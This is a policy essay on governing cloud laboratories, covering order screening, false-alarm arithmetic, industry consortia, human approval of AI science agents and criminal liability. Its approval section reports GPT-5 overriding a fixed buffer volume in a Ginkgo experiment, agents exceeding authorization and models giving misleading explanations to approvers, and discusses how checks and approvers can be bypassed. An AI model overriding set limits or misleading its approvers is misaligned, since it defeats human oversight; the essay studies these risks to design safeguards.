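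Record keeping is probably the cheapest requirement, since the machines' logs already exist. To be useful to an investigator, the logs would have to be linked to the customer's identity, each version of the protocol and the reason for approving it. Keeping these records for eight years, as the White House policy requires of DNA suppliers, would be a sensible starting point.

Requiring labs to report refusals is more delicate. If a lab turns someone away and tells nobody, that person can try another lab with a more convincing story. But labs refuse orders for many innocent reasons, such as a missing document or an experiment that the robots can't perform. Requiring a report of every refusal would make the few important reports hard to find and could put honest scientists' names in FBI files. A better rule would require a report only when a safety concern remains after the lab has questioned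 the customer, which is roughly the standard the White House policy sets for suppliers. The law would also need to protect labs that report in good faith and give customers a way to correct mistakes.

Screening could also expose trade secrets. A DNA order reveals one sequence, but a protocol can reveal which disease a company is working on and how. S. 3741 would shield customer information in its shared system from public records requests, and a cloud lab law could do the same. The law could also keep most screening inside the lab and allow only suspicious cases to be shared. Sharing those cases would be harder than it is for DNA. Two DNA suppliers can compare coded versions of a sequence without revealing it, because a sequence is a string of letters. Customers can describe the same experiment in many ways, so two labs might not recognize that each was running half of the same project unless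 they exchanged details that their customers want to keep private.

### False alarms

Dangerous orders are presumably very rare, and this limits what even a good screening system can do. Assume that a cloud lab receives 10,000 orders, of which one is malicious. Its screening has a 95% chance of flagging the malicious order and a 1% chance of flagging a harmless one. All four numbers are invented for illustration. The expected results are:

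- true alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

There are therefore about 100 false alarms for each expected true one, and a flagged order has slightly less than a 1% chance of being malicious. A lab that refused every flagged order would turn away about 100 honest orders for each malicious one it stopped. So someone has to review the alarms, and the workload depends on how long each review takes. Reviewing 101 alarms takes about 50 hours at half an hour each, which is a small burden, but at two working days each it takes about 1,600 hours, or most of one person's working year.

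Gronvall told KPBS in 2019 that DNA suppliers could automate most of their screening, but that an order close to a match took up the time of a highly paid employee. A cloud lab reviewer may need longer, because they have to understand a whole experiment. Contracts as large as Emerald's leave more money for review than the price of a single gene does, but a university facility or a new company might find it much harder to pay for.

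Reviewers could also grow careless, because someone who has cleared 99 alarms in a row will tend to expect the hundredth to be harmless too. Random test orders, like the adversarial tests in S. 3741, would help keep reviewers alert and let the regulator measure how many dangerous orders get through.

The assumed 95% detection rate is generous for novel work, where Brockmann and colleagues see few warning signs. Suppose the system catches only 20% of malicious orders that involve something new. Harmless orders still produce 100 false alarms, so there are about 500 false alarms for each expected true one. The lab could make the system more sensitive, but it would then flag more harmless orders too.

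AI agents could add to the screening work if they send many small orders where a person would send one large one. A lab could limit this by screening the whole series once, along with the range of changes the agent may make, and reviewing it again only if the agent goes outside that range.

These problems affect customer checks less. If 200 customers placed the 10,000 orders, the lab could check each customer once and use what it learned whenever one of their orders raised an alarm. A phone call to a known research group might settle most alarms in minutes. Customer checks would do little to stop a malicious employee of a respected institution, but they might deter people who don't want to give their names.

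The law could therefore begin by requiring every lab that runs biological or highly toxic chemical experiments for outsiders to check its customers and keep records. It could require full protocol review only for orders that involve disease-causing organisms, toxins or highly toxic chemicals, or that aim to change what an organism can do. If 500 of the 10,000 orders, including the malicious one, fell into that group, the same error rates would give about five false alarms for each expected true one. That ratio depends on the malicious order being in the group, and a dishonest customer would describe it so that it wasn't. The lab would therefore have to test some samples from the supposedly harmless orders and read a random selection of their protocols.

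## Can cloud labs govern themselves?

Cloud labs can set rules without waiting for Congress, and to some extent they already do. Providers publish terms that limit what customers may send and run, and at least some screen experiments. But they have no common standard, and no outside body appears to check whether they do what they promise. The closest model for cloud labs is the consortium that synthetic DNA companies formed in 2009, when they had a similar problem and agreed on shared screening rules.

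### What providers promise

Emerald Cloud Lab's *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (20 October 2023) sets fairly detailed rules. Customers must describe their samples truthfully and may send or create only materials that a Biosafety Level 2 laboratory can handle. Level 2 is the second-lowest of four levels, so the rule excludes pathogens such as Ebola. Emerald won't accept a potentially hazardous substance that is new to its system until the company has certified the customer's description. Customers also warrant that their experiments are not "objectively dangerous to one skilled in the art", and they must obtain any permits that restricted materials need.

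Under its terms, Emerald may inspect samples, experiments and instructions, destroy or return dangerous material, refuse any experiment for any reason, suspend an account immediately and ban a customer permanently. A lab that used all these powers well could do most of what a screening law would require. However, Emerald doesn't promise to inspect every order. Customers must disclose what is in a sample, but they don't have to explain what they want the results for.

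Emerald's terms also restrict use of the service to "a human being" working through its interface or programming tools. The examples that follow, such as indexing the system or training machine learning models on it, suggest Emerald was thinking of data scraping rather than AI science agents. A biochemist who submitted a protocol written by an agent would probably comply, but an agent that submitted runs by itself might need Emerald's written permission. The terms on Ginkgo Bioworks' *Build Your Own Lab* page define an authorized user as an employee or contractor of the customer, which does not obviously include an agent.

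Strateos has been much less specific. *The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) Innovations Dialogue*, its statement for a panel on 20 August 2020, called biosecurity "vital" and pointed to the company's publications and its work with the US National Defense University on potential misuse. It did not name a screening step, a banned material or an outside check. The statement shows that the company was already aware of the problem, but a customer or regulator could not use it to judge what Strateos would refuse.

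Emerald's terms don't provide for an outside check either. Kleinbaum's 2024 claim that Emerald vets users and experiments also came from the company itself. In March 2026, the policies displayed in Emerald Cloud Lab's *Security Center* covered access control, asset management and data management, which concern protecting information rather than deciding which experiments to run.

*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a forum post from March 2026, presents it as somewhat reassuring that new customers must discuss their protocols and goals with a provider's staff. But discussing whether an experiment will work is not a security check, and an employee who wants to win a contract may not press a customer about their motives.

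### RAND's proposed consortium

In November 2024, Lee and Del Castello of RAND proposed that cloud labs adopt standard security measures, routine evaluations and AI-based monitoring, ideally through a consortium. Brockmann and colleagues, who cite their commentary, write that press reports and professional articles about the risk had already led at least some providers to screen experiments. Publicity can therefore change providers' practices, but it doesn't ensure that they all adopt the same ones.

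The three measures would support one another. With standard measures, every lab would ask customers similar questions. Routine evaluations would show whether staff asked those questions and acted on the answers. AI-based monitoring could compare every protocol with later changes to it, which would take a person far too long in a busy lab. A consortium could spread the cost of developing the software and training people to review its alarms, which would help small firms most.

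No provider or government appears to have announced such a consortium by late 2026. The March 2026 forum post was still calling for standards and industry groups, so that evading the checks would take more than "just switching suppliers".

A consortium would also be useful to governments. Brockmann and colleagues call industry associations "multipliers" because officials can use them to explain rules to many companies at once and hear about problems that a company might not want to raise alone. They warn that big conferences run by export control authorities can turn into meetings of large, established companies. A cloud lab consortium could have the same problem if its fees or paperwork kept out start-ups, which are the most likely to lack proper compliance staff.

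### How DNA suppliers organized

Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in November 2009: Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies. They had spent over three years consulting the FBI, other US departments and European governments, according to their founding announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. HHS published its draft guidance for DNA suppliers the same month, so the industry and the government were developing their rules together.

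The members agreed on a common protocol with five parts. They would screen the full sequence of every gene order against a database of regulated pathogens and at least one international sequence databank. They would also screen customers, keep records, refuse and report problem orders, and comply with regulations. Cloud labs could copy the last four parts with few changes, but sequence screening would be much harder to copy because there is no equivalent database for whole experiments.

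The common estimate that the consortium's members make up about 80% of the industry is uncertain. European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) put the market share of the five founders alone at 80%. After other companies had joined, Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* put the whole consortium at "roughly 80% of the industry". Both figures could be right if the rest of the market grew as fast as the membership. People may also have just repeated the original figure, which appeared in coverage of the founders' own announcement.

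Even an accurate market share would be a poor measure of protection. If members make 80% of sales, most customers will buy from a supplier that screens, but a malicious customer would look for one that doesn't. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that adoption of screening is uneven around the world and that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

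The IGSC also required companies to demonstrate that they could screen before it admitted them, but did not require another test afterwards, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. A member could therefore pass the entry test, lose its best screener the next year and remain in good standing. A consortium of cloud labs would have even more reason to retest its members, since their equipment and range of experiments change often.

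Part of the difficulty is deciding what makes a good test. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes a prototype set of test sequences built by an IGSC working group, which found accuracy hard to assess because biological risks are so varied and definitions of risk are ambiguous. A cloud lab consortium would need a set of test protocols instead, including harmless experiments that look alarming and worrying ones that look routine. Members would have to keep the set secret and replace it regularly, or labs could learn to recognize the tests.

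DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall (2017) wrote in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* that IGSC members screened orders of double-stranded DNA longer than 200 base pairs, the paired letters of DNA. Federal policy now sets the threshold at 50 base pairs. A consortium can change its threshold faster than Congress can amend a law, but its members pay for the extra work and may put off a change until a customer or a government insists.

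### IBBIS and the seal of approval

Two other efforts try to make screening easier to adopt and to recognize. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) is an independent organization that develops biosecurity norms and tools, including the Common Mechanism for screening DNA orders, which began as a project of NTI and the World Economic Forum. NTI planned for the Common Mechanism to screen sequences, help with customer checks, and work with benchtop synthesizers. Shared tools like this give small firms less reason to say that screening costs too much.

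IBBIS also works on formal standards. *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (Peresson, 2025) explains that an international standard for DNA synthesis, ISO 20688-2, has a biosecurity section that outlines the expected screening but gives few details. IBBIS is evaluating that section, writing extra guidance for suppliers and mapping what suppliers do. All of this concerns DNA, so it would help a cloud lab that makes genes but not one that tests a customer's chemicals. IBBIS could still be a sensible host for a cloud lab standard, because it already brings governments and companies together and doesn't sell laboratory services.

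The second effort would cover cloud labs more directly. *Biosecurity Seal of Approval* sets out possible requirements for a certificate, drawn up by a working group that NTI convened. DNA suppliers would screen sequences and users, and biofoundries and companies selling other synthetic biology tools and services would screen their orders and customers. Researchers would buy only from companies that screen. This last requirement gives the seal its commercial value, since a lab without a seal would lose the business of every institution that wanted to keep one.

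The working group wrote these requirements to guide discussions and pilot projects, not as rules for an operating scheme. They also include a "no undercut" principle for scientific publishing. If one organization rejects research as too risky, another should not publish it without consulting someone first. Cloud labs could apply the same principle to experiments. A lab that received an order another lab had refused on security grounds would have to find out why before accepting it.

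### When voluntary rules work

*Standards in biosafety & biosecurity* (Hadshar, 2023), a short review based partly on anonymous interviews, lists several reasons why laboratories follow voluntary standards: a sense of responsibility, access to markets, and norms that spread through international training. Hadshar thinks compliance may sometimes be higher with voluntary standards than with compulsory ones, though with only 60% confidence. She is more confident that the evidence on biological standards is poor, partly because the standards seldom require anyone to report results.

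Cloud labs have several advantages in governing themselves. Only a handful sell varied experiments to outsiders, so their managers could meet in one room and would quickly notice if a competitor stopped cooperating. They also share a reputation, so a poisoning traced to one would frighten the customers and investors of all the others, and might bring a much harsher law than any of them wanted. Finally, they have an immediate reason to know what is on their machines. As the forum post points out, engineers walk around these facilities and handle the equipment, so a hidden pathogen could infect them.

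Large customers could strengthen these incentives. A drug company that spends several hundred thousand dollars a year can ask for evidence of screening before it signs a contract, and the provider will probably supply it. The company may care less about bioterrorism than about a police investigation interrupting its own experiments, but either concern gives the provider a reason to screen.

Independent audits would let customers rely on these promises. An auditor could sample records and place test orders, as a government inspector could. To stay independent, the auditor should answer to the consortium as a whole. The consortium should publish at least the result, because a report that only the lab sees would do little to discipline a careless lab.

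### When they fail

A consortium can expel a member that breaks its rules, but it has no power over labs that never joined. Self-governance is therefore weakest against a cheaper outside lab that doesn't screen. If members lose enough business to it, some will start to relax their own standards.

Even a consortium that every lab joined would need its members to communicate. Suppose five labs each have a 95% chance of refusing a dangerous order, and a malicious customer tries one after another. If each lab decides independently and tells nobody, the chance that all five refuse is

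0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so the customer has about a 23% chance of finding a lab that accepts, compared with 5% at any single lab. If the first lab to refuse warned the others, most of that extra risk would disappear. The calculation changes if every lab uses the same screening software. An order that fools one lab would then probably fool them all, but a customer who was refused once would gain less by trying again.

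Confidentiality makes such warnings difficult. Emerald's terms require it to keep customers' content private, though it may inspect the content itself and disclose it to comply with a government request. The terms don't expressly allow the company to warn a rival lab, or to report a suspicious order to the FBI before the FBI asks. Consortium members would need to add a clause to their terms permitting both. A warning could name the customer and give the general reason for concern, but leave out the protocol unless the second lab received a similar order.

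Companies may also worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A rule that every member must screen its customers is fairly easy to defend, because each lab still decides whom to serve. A shared blacklist is riskier, since a customer listed by mistake could lose access to the whole market. A safety motive doesn't automatically excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Cloud labs could reduce the risk by sharing facts about customers rather than decisions to reject them, letting customers appeal, and asking the Justice Department for its view before they start.

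The last weakness is the lack of an effective penalty. Expulsion does a member little harm if customers don't know or care who belongs. The consortium also loses fees and influence when it expels a member, which may make the other members reluctant to do it.

### Making a standard binding by contract

Funders and customers can supply the missing penalty. NIH already does this by making its biosafety guidelines a condition of its grants.

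DNA suppliers offer a closer parallel because the pressure on them came through purchasing. *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, a presentation by Diggans (2025) for the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, explains how suppliers qualified for federally funded orders under the 2024 framework. They had to attest that they screened orders and customers, reported suspicious orders, kept records and protected their information systems. Some suppliers advertise such attestations. Elegen's *Biosecurity* page, for example, lists the company's IGSC membership and offers an attestation to download. The November 2026 policy adds certification and testing to suppliers' own attestations.

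A university, foundation or drug company could use the same method with cloud labs. Its contract could require the lab to meet a named standard, pass an independent audit each year and report any serious failure. These terms would have to cover all of the lab's customers. If a drug company required screening only of its own orders, the lab would screen the customer least likely to cause trouble and could skip orders from customers it doesn't know.

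Insurers could also pressure labs by charging less to those that passed an audit or refusing to cover those that didn't screen. They would have trouble setting premiums because there are no known cases of misuse to learn from. An insurer might therefore exclude the risk, which would protect the insurer without making the lab more careful.

AI developers have a different kind of leverage because they control access to the models that drive many AI science agents. Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic already withholds protein design and other biology research capabilities from general users of its most capable model. A developer that offered such capabilities to selected customers could require them to send experiments only to labs that met an agreed standard. It could partly enforce this rule by letting the agent connect only to approved labs. A customer could still email the agent's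 protocol to another lab, or use a model that anyone can download and run. The rule would therefore work best on companies that want to keep their access, and those companies are already less likely than a malicious stranger to choose a careless lab.

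## When should a human have to approve what an AI agent does in a lab?

A human authorization rule requires a named person to approve a defined action before an AI agent can carry it out. The hard part is choosing which actions need approval. If too few do, people may learn about a dangerous experiment only from its results. If thousands do, the person responsible will probably stop reading the requests. An experiment that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026 makes it possible to quantify this problem.

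### What GPT-5 did in Ginkgo's lab

OpenAI and Ginkgo wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of broken-up cells rather than in living ones. The reaction needs DNA, cell extract, salts, an energy source and many other ingredients, whose effects on one another are hard to predict. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 model designed the mixtures and Ginkgo's cloud lab in Boston tested them. Each mixture made a green fluorescent protein, so the machines could measure how much protein it made by how brightly it glowed.

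Each plastic plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts, received the measurements, wrote notes on what might explain them and designed the next plates. In six months the lab ran more than 580 plates and tested about 36,000 mixtures. These totals need some caution because the paper also gives lower counts of 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures for the six rounds of the experiment.

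The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published method. That comparison comes from follow-up tests that people ran by hand in small tubes, where the reaction yields more than it does on plates. How much GPT-5 contributed to the saving is also hard to tell. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, just after the team had given the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the best existing method. The team had also improved the DNA and the cell extract. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one cell-free system. All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which paid for the work.

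People set the goal, prepared the ingredients, loaded the machines and monitored the lab remotely. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the instructions that ran the equipment, because the team had decided not to let GPT-5 do so. Staff changed the stock solutions after GPT-5 wrote in its notes that identical wells were giving different results. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 new ingredients, but people decided whether to buy them. The team asked it to rank the ingredients, then obtained the ones that were commercially available.

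The main safeguard was an automatic check on each design, which enforced the plate layout, controls, available ingredients and permitted volumes. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed this check. Two faulty plates out of 480 still got through, and the team discovered them only after they had run. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, so the wells held more liquid than the rules allowed. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well. Both plates were harmless, but the first shows that a model may override a fixed limit if the software allows it.

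Smith and colleagues do not describe anyone approving the plates one by one. In the first three rounds, a second language model acting as a "principal investigator" scored the valid designs. The team used no scores in the next two rounds, and in the last round it graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria that human experts had written. The second model's scores were a poor guide, since the best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores. Those scores measured scientific quality rather than safety, but a lab that wanted to replace a human approver with another AI system would still need evidence that the system could recognize a bad plan.

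Chan and colleagues recount that in 2023 an earlier agent, Coscientist, which was built on GPT-4, designed and carried out chemical reactions on automated hardware. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a study in which most deployed agents still depended on human evaluation, and reliability was the top obstacle to using them more freely.

### Which actions should wait for a person?

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) proposes matching oversight to the risk of the work and the autonomy of the system. Ross King led the team behind Adam, an early robot scientist that studied yeast, and he is enthusiastic about automated research. He would let an agent choose routine experiments but require explicit human authorization for hazardous or irreversible actions and for high-risk experiments. He would also restrict agents' freedom to buy materials and order synthesis. Under his proposal,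 a lab should give an agent more autonomy only after it has proved reliable with less, and success in one kind of work, such as analysing the literature, would not count as evidence that it can do another, such as running a chemistry lab.

King's criteria can be applied to the main stages of a cloud lab order, though he doesn't list checkpoints for these labs himself. The easiest case is opening an account, which a human should always do because it happens rarely, takes a few minutes and gives the provider a person to hold responsible. An agent that could open accounts freely could also spread one experiment across several labs, whether or not anyone had told it to.

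Buying biological material deserves more care than buying salts or plastic plates, because a microbe can multiply after it arrives. A spending limit is a weak safeguard, since a dangerous piece of DNA may cost less than a week's supply of pipette tips. A better safeguard would be a list of the materials, quantities and suppliers the agent may use. The agent could then reorder ordinary supplies by itself but would need a person's approval to order a new organism or gene.

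Starting a run is the most frequent decision, and the one least suited to a single rule for every experiment. A run that repeats an approved test with a little more salt hardly needs human approval, but one that grows a disease-causing organism for the first time does, because an accident or a bad result could be impossible to undo.

A change in an agent's goal can be hard to notice. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers reversed the goal of an AI model meant for drug discovery, so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates. An agent in a cloud lab could make a similar change while the robots kept making the same measurements. The person who approves a project should therefore approve what the agent is trying to increase or reduce, and the lab should not let the agent change that goal without new approval.

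Shipping a product also meets King's test of irreversibility, because the provider loses control of the material once it leaves the building. Shipments are much less common than runs, so a staff member could reasonably check each one against the original order and confirm the recipient.

Human approval protects against different risks depending on whether the approver works for the customer or the provider. A scientist who supervises their own agent can catch its mistakes, but a malicious customer would approve every step, so approval by the customer mainly protects against the agent's errors. To prevent deliberate misuse, the provider needs its own reviewer for the riskiest actions, in addition to screening the order. King suggests that each institution draw up a "responsibility map" before it uses an autonomous system, naming who may authorize each class of experiment, who monitors it and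 who can stop it. For a cloud lab, the map would have to cover both the customer's organization and the provider's.

### The work of reviewing 36,000 experiments

Suppose someone had to approve every mixture in the GPT-5 experiment and spent two minutes on each:

36,000 × 2 minutes = 72,000 minutes = 1,200 hours

Over six months, that is about 46 hours a week, more than a full-time job. Approving every physical action would take far longer, because the lab made four copies of each mixture and added several liquids to each well.

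The reviewer could instead approve a whole plate or a whole round. The times in the table are assumptions, but the numbers of mixtures, plates and rounds come from the paper.

| Unit of approval | Number | Time for each | Total time | What the reviewer could no longer see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 36,000 | 2 minutes | 1,200 hours | How the mixtures fit together as a project |
| Plate | 580 | 10 minutes | About 97 hours | Most individual mixtures, and gradual changes from plate to plate |
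| Round | 6 | 8 hours | 48 hours | Individual mixtures, most faulty plates and any change made during the round |

In the last three rounds, the lab ran 238 plates in two months, or about four a day. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each plate could get through them in about 40 minutes a day. That would leave less than eight seconds for each mixture, so the reviewer would rely on a summary or look only for unfamiliar ingredients. They would probably notice a plate that contained nothing but two sugars, but might miss a few wells with an unusual combination.

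Reviewing each round shows more clearly where the project is going. Someone comparing the third round with the fourth would see that the model had new ingredients and internet access. But the final round contained 7,809 mixtures, so a reviewer with eight hours would have under four seconds for each and would in practice be approving a description of the round.

A bounded plan lets the agent act within preset limits. For the GPT-5 experiment, the plan could have fixed the protein, the goal, the permitted ingredients and their maximum amounts, the equipment and the number of plates. The team would have needed new approval to add ingredients, change the DNA or connect the model to the internet. That would have meant four or five decisions in six months, each about a change to what the model could do.

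Whoever approves such a plan won't see what happens inside the limits, so almost everything the limits allow has to be safe. This is easier to judge for some kinds of work than for others. King warns that an agent may combine individually permitted actions into an unsafe sequence. A list of 30 chemicals can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. A chemist could check the pairs for dangerous reactions, perhaps with software, but would struggle to consider every larger combination at every temperature.

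The lightest arrangement is to require human approval only for requests that software flags as unusual. This takes little time, but it works only if the software flags the right requests. Neither of the two faulty plates would have reached a reviewer, because the checking program had passed both.

Experiments like Ginkgo's, which use harmless materials and a fixed method, seem well suited to having a person approve a bounded plan and review a few randomly chosen plates. If a project alters a disease-causing organism, a person should approve at least each batch, and each run if a mistake could be serious. This stricter rule would be less of a burden there than the calculation suggests, since few such projects would need 36,000 experiments.

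### Could approval become a formality?

King warns that a lab can seem accountable when it isn't, if the person who signs off on the machines' work does so in name only. The approver needs enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene. Approvers can also grow careless, as reviewers of screening alarms can. In the GPT-5 experiment, only one plate in every 240 was faulty, so a reviewer could have approved plates for weeks before seeing one that should have been refused.

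The best remedy for inattentive approval is to ask for fewer approvals and have each request reviewed carefully. A lab could also ask approvers to record the main hazard in their own words, which is harder than clicking a button if they haven't read the plan. It could check whether they are paying attention by sending occasional test requests, like the test orders used to check screening.

Others will object that approval sacrifices the speed that makes automation attractive. King agrees that requiring it for every machine action could slow science without making it more reliable. The delay depends on when the agent has to wait. Waiting one day before each of the six rounds would have added about 3% to a six-month project. The reactions usually took 20 hours, so a reviewer could often have checked the plans for the next plates while the current ones were running. Approval would cause much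 longer delays for an agent that adjusts an experiment every few minutes, so limits set in advance make more sense for that kind of work than repeated requests.

A reviewer may also know less than the agent. King cites an analysis of 106 experimental studies, which found that people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were particularly common in decision-making, and adding a person often reduced performance when the AI was already better. A technician who kept rejecting GPT-5's mixtures because they looked odd could have made the results worse.

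This is a good reason to ask approvers narrower questions than whether an experiment is clever. They can judge whether it uses a material outside the plan, whether it could make an organism more harmful and whether anyone can reverse it. A biosafety officer may answer these better than an expert in protein synthesis. The studies King cites also don't settle how well people catch rare and dangerous actions, which is what approvers are for. But King points out that scientists who have never done an experiment by hand may be unable to work out why an automated one has failed, so labs that rely on human approval will have to keep their approvers in practice.

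The hardest objection to answer is that the agent may describe its plan misleadingly. An approver often reads the agent's own explanation, and King notes that language models can give persuasive explanations that don't reflect how they reached their conclusions. In tests during 2026, AI agents went beyond what people had authorized. Unintentional errors can also get past an approver. The error behind the plate of sugars was in the code, so someone who read only a description of GPT-5's planned mixtures could have approved it.

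The provider's software should produce the document that the person approves. It could read the machine instructions and list every material, quantity and destination, along with any changes since the last approved version. The lab should run exactly the version that was approved, and cancel the approval if the agent changes it. The agent could still add an explanation, but the approver wouldn't have to rely on that explanation to know what the robots would do. The agent could still hide its reasons for a harmful experiment, but hiding an unapproved ingredient would be harder.

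King would also have evaluators test agents before labs rely on them. The tests would check whether an agent stays within its permissions, recognizes hazardous requests, refers difficult cases to a person and stops safely. Some should have users try to trick the agent. Such tests can show that an agent usually asks for approval when it should, but they can't guarantee that it always will, so the lab needs limits that work even when the agent doesn't cooperate.

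### Limits that the agent cannot change

A lab's own software can block a command even if the agent has issued it and a human has approved it. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework from a group of Chinese research institutions, places a layer of safety software between the AI planner and the equipment. Its premise is that a well-formed command can still be dangerous, because a language model may be able to write an instruction without being able to predict its physical effects.

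The designers first describe the safe states of the laboratory as a set of limits on temperature, pressure, the position of robot arms and so on. For each limit they define a number *h* that measures the remaining safety margin and reaches zero at the boundary. The software then compares the agent's command, *u*AI, with the commands that would keep the equipment safe and picks the closest one:

choose *u* to minimize |*u* − *u*AI|², while keeping d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

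The condition limits how fast the margin may shrink, and the limit gets stricter as the margin gets smaller. The constant γ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose a reactor must stay below 80°C and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 60°C the margin is 20 degrees, so the software allows heating of up to 2 degrees a minute. At 78°C it allows only 0.2. If the agent requests 5 degrees a minute at 60°C, the software reduces the rate to 2, but it would leave a request for 1 unchanged.

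*Safe-SDL* adds a procedure borrowed from databases, in which a failure at any stage stops the operation and leaves a record. The software records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the operation and tests the result against the limits before it lets the machines start. Afterwards it confirms that the laboratory is in the expected state. A request for human authorization would fit well just before the machines start, when the approver could see the simulated result as well as the plan.

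These guarantees depend on accurate sensors and a correct model of the equipment. They also protect against physical accidents more than misuse. A plate containing a toxin can sit at 30°C without breaking any limit on temperature or pressure. The lab can use the same layer to enforce other limits, such as a list of permitted materials, a maximum quantity or a fixed delivery address. However, someone must first decide what those limits should be, and a mislabelled tube would still get past them.

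The agent must not be able to alter the limits. King argues that emergency stops and safety interlocks, which cut power when a door opens or two machines might collide, should work independently of the AI. It is less clear whether an agent should be able to read the rules. From the fourth round, the OpenAI and Ginkgo team gave GPT-5 access to the program that checked its designs. Knowing the rules can help a model write valid designs, and there is little reason to hide rules about plate layouts. But access to a check meant to stop misuse could help someone find its gaps.

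### What laws and developers require

No general law in the United States or the European Union appears to require a person to approve the experiments an AI agent runs. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues write that existing policy does not address the dual-use concerns raised by capable models and remotely accessible laboratories. The new AI laws mostly place duties on the companies that develop models, while laboratory laws regulate materials, premises and staff. An agent that operates a cloud lab falls partly under each, but neither specifies when the agent needs a person's approval.

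The EU's AI Act will require developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can monitor, override and stop them, but this rule has yet to take effect. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, but not laboratory research. An AI component that keeps a robot from injuring staff might count as high-risk under the separate provisions on product safety, but an agent that chooses which experiment to run probably wouldn't. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This exemption could cover an agent that a lab built for its own work, though not a general-purpose model such as GPT-5.

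Even for high-risk systems, the Act generally requires that people be able to intervene, without requiring them to approve each action. But when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical feature, at least two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Legislators could write a similar rule for specified experiments, with one approver from the customer and another from the provider.

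The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model helping with biological or chemical weapons, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose comparable duties from January 2027. None of these laws requires a cloud lab to have a person approve an agent's instructions before a robot carries them out.

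Developers' own policies also do not require human approval of laboratory experiments. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies banned the development of biological and chemical weapons and required human review before anyone used its models to automate high-stakes decisions in listed sensitive areas, such as medicine, law and critical infrastructure. Laboratory experiments were not on the list. In its February 2026 announcement, OpenAI wrote that the protein work might have implications for biosecurity, which it would assess through its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. It promised safeguards for models and systems but did not commit to human approval of experiments. Anthropic restricts a model's biology capabilities to selected customers, which controls who can use the model but not what they do with it in a laboratory.

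Rules that cover only models would also be fairly easy to evade. Chan and colleagues cite work showing that a model can give help as part of an agent that it would withhold when used alone. A customer could also switch to a freely downloadable model. King therefore wants regulators to consider the whole system of models, software, instruments and people. A duty on the lab would apply whichever model the customer used, and only the lab can physically stop a run. Developers could help by building agents that pause at the required points and record who approved what.

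A lab could comply with such a duty only if it knew it was dealing with an agent. An agent that uses a scientist's password looks the same to the lab as the scientist does, and a person can also paste an agent's protocol into an order form. The law could require customers to give their agents separate credentials, with their own spending limits and an expiry date. For the most dangerous experiments, it would be simpler to require a person's approval no matter who or what sent the instructions.

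## Who is liable when a cloud lab runs a harmful experiment?

If a cloud lab's work injures someone, prosecutors could bring criminal charges, the victim could sue for compensation, and the provider and customer could bring contract claims against each other. Criminal liability depends mainly on what people knew, civil liability usually on how carefully they acted, and contractual liability on what they promised. No court appears to have decided a case about a harmful cloud lab experiment, so lawyers would have to argue from statutes and rulings about other laboratories and products.

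### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The main US statute on biological weapons, section 175 of the federal criminal code, punishes anyone who "knowingly" develops, produces, transfers or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. The maximum sentence is life in prison. Section 229, on chemical weapons, also requires knowledge. It defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose, so a toxic chemical doesn't count if the person intends it for research or another peaceful use and its type and quantity fit that use. In 2014 the Supreme Court read section 229 narrowly, refusing to apply it to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals to hurt a rival and leaving such cases to the states.

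A provider that believed a customer's lie would usually lack the required knowledge. For example, a provider might test a toxin for a customer who falsely claims to be developing an antidote. The provider would know that it was handling a toxin but think the purpose was medical. Believing a weak story may be careless, but carelessness is not enough for a conviction under either section. The customer could still be guilty, even if an innocent lab or an AI agent ran the tests, because federal law treats someone who wilfully causes another to commit a criminal act as if they had done it themselves.

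A provider can't avoid liability by refusing to look at what a customer's experiment does. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A manager who suspected a weapons project and told staff not to open the protocol would risk liability, while one who never thought about the possibility probably would not. A company is also generally responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, so if a technician recognized a weapon and finished the run anyway, the company could face charges too.

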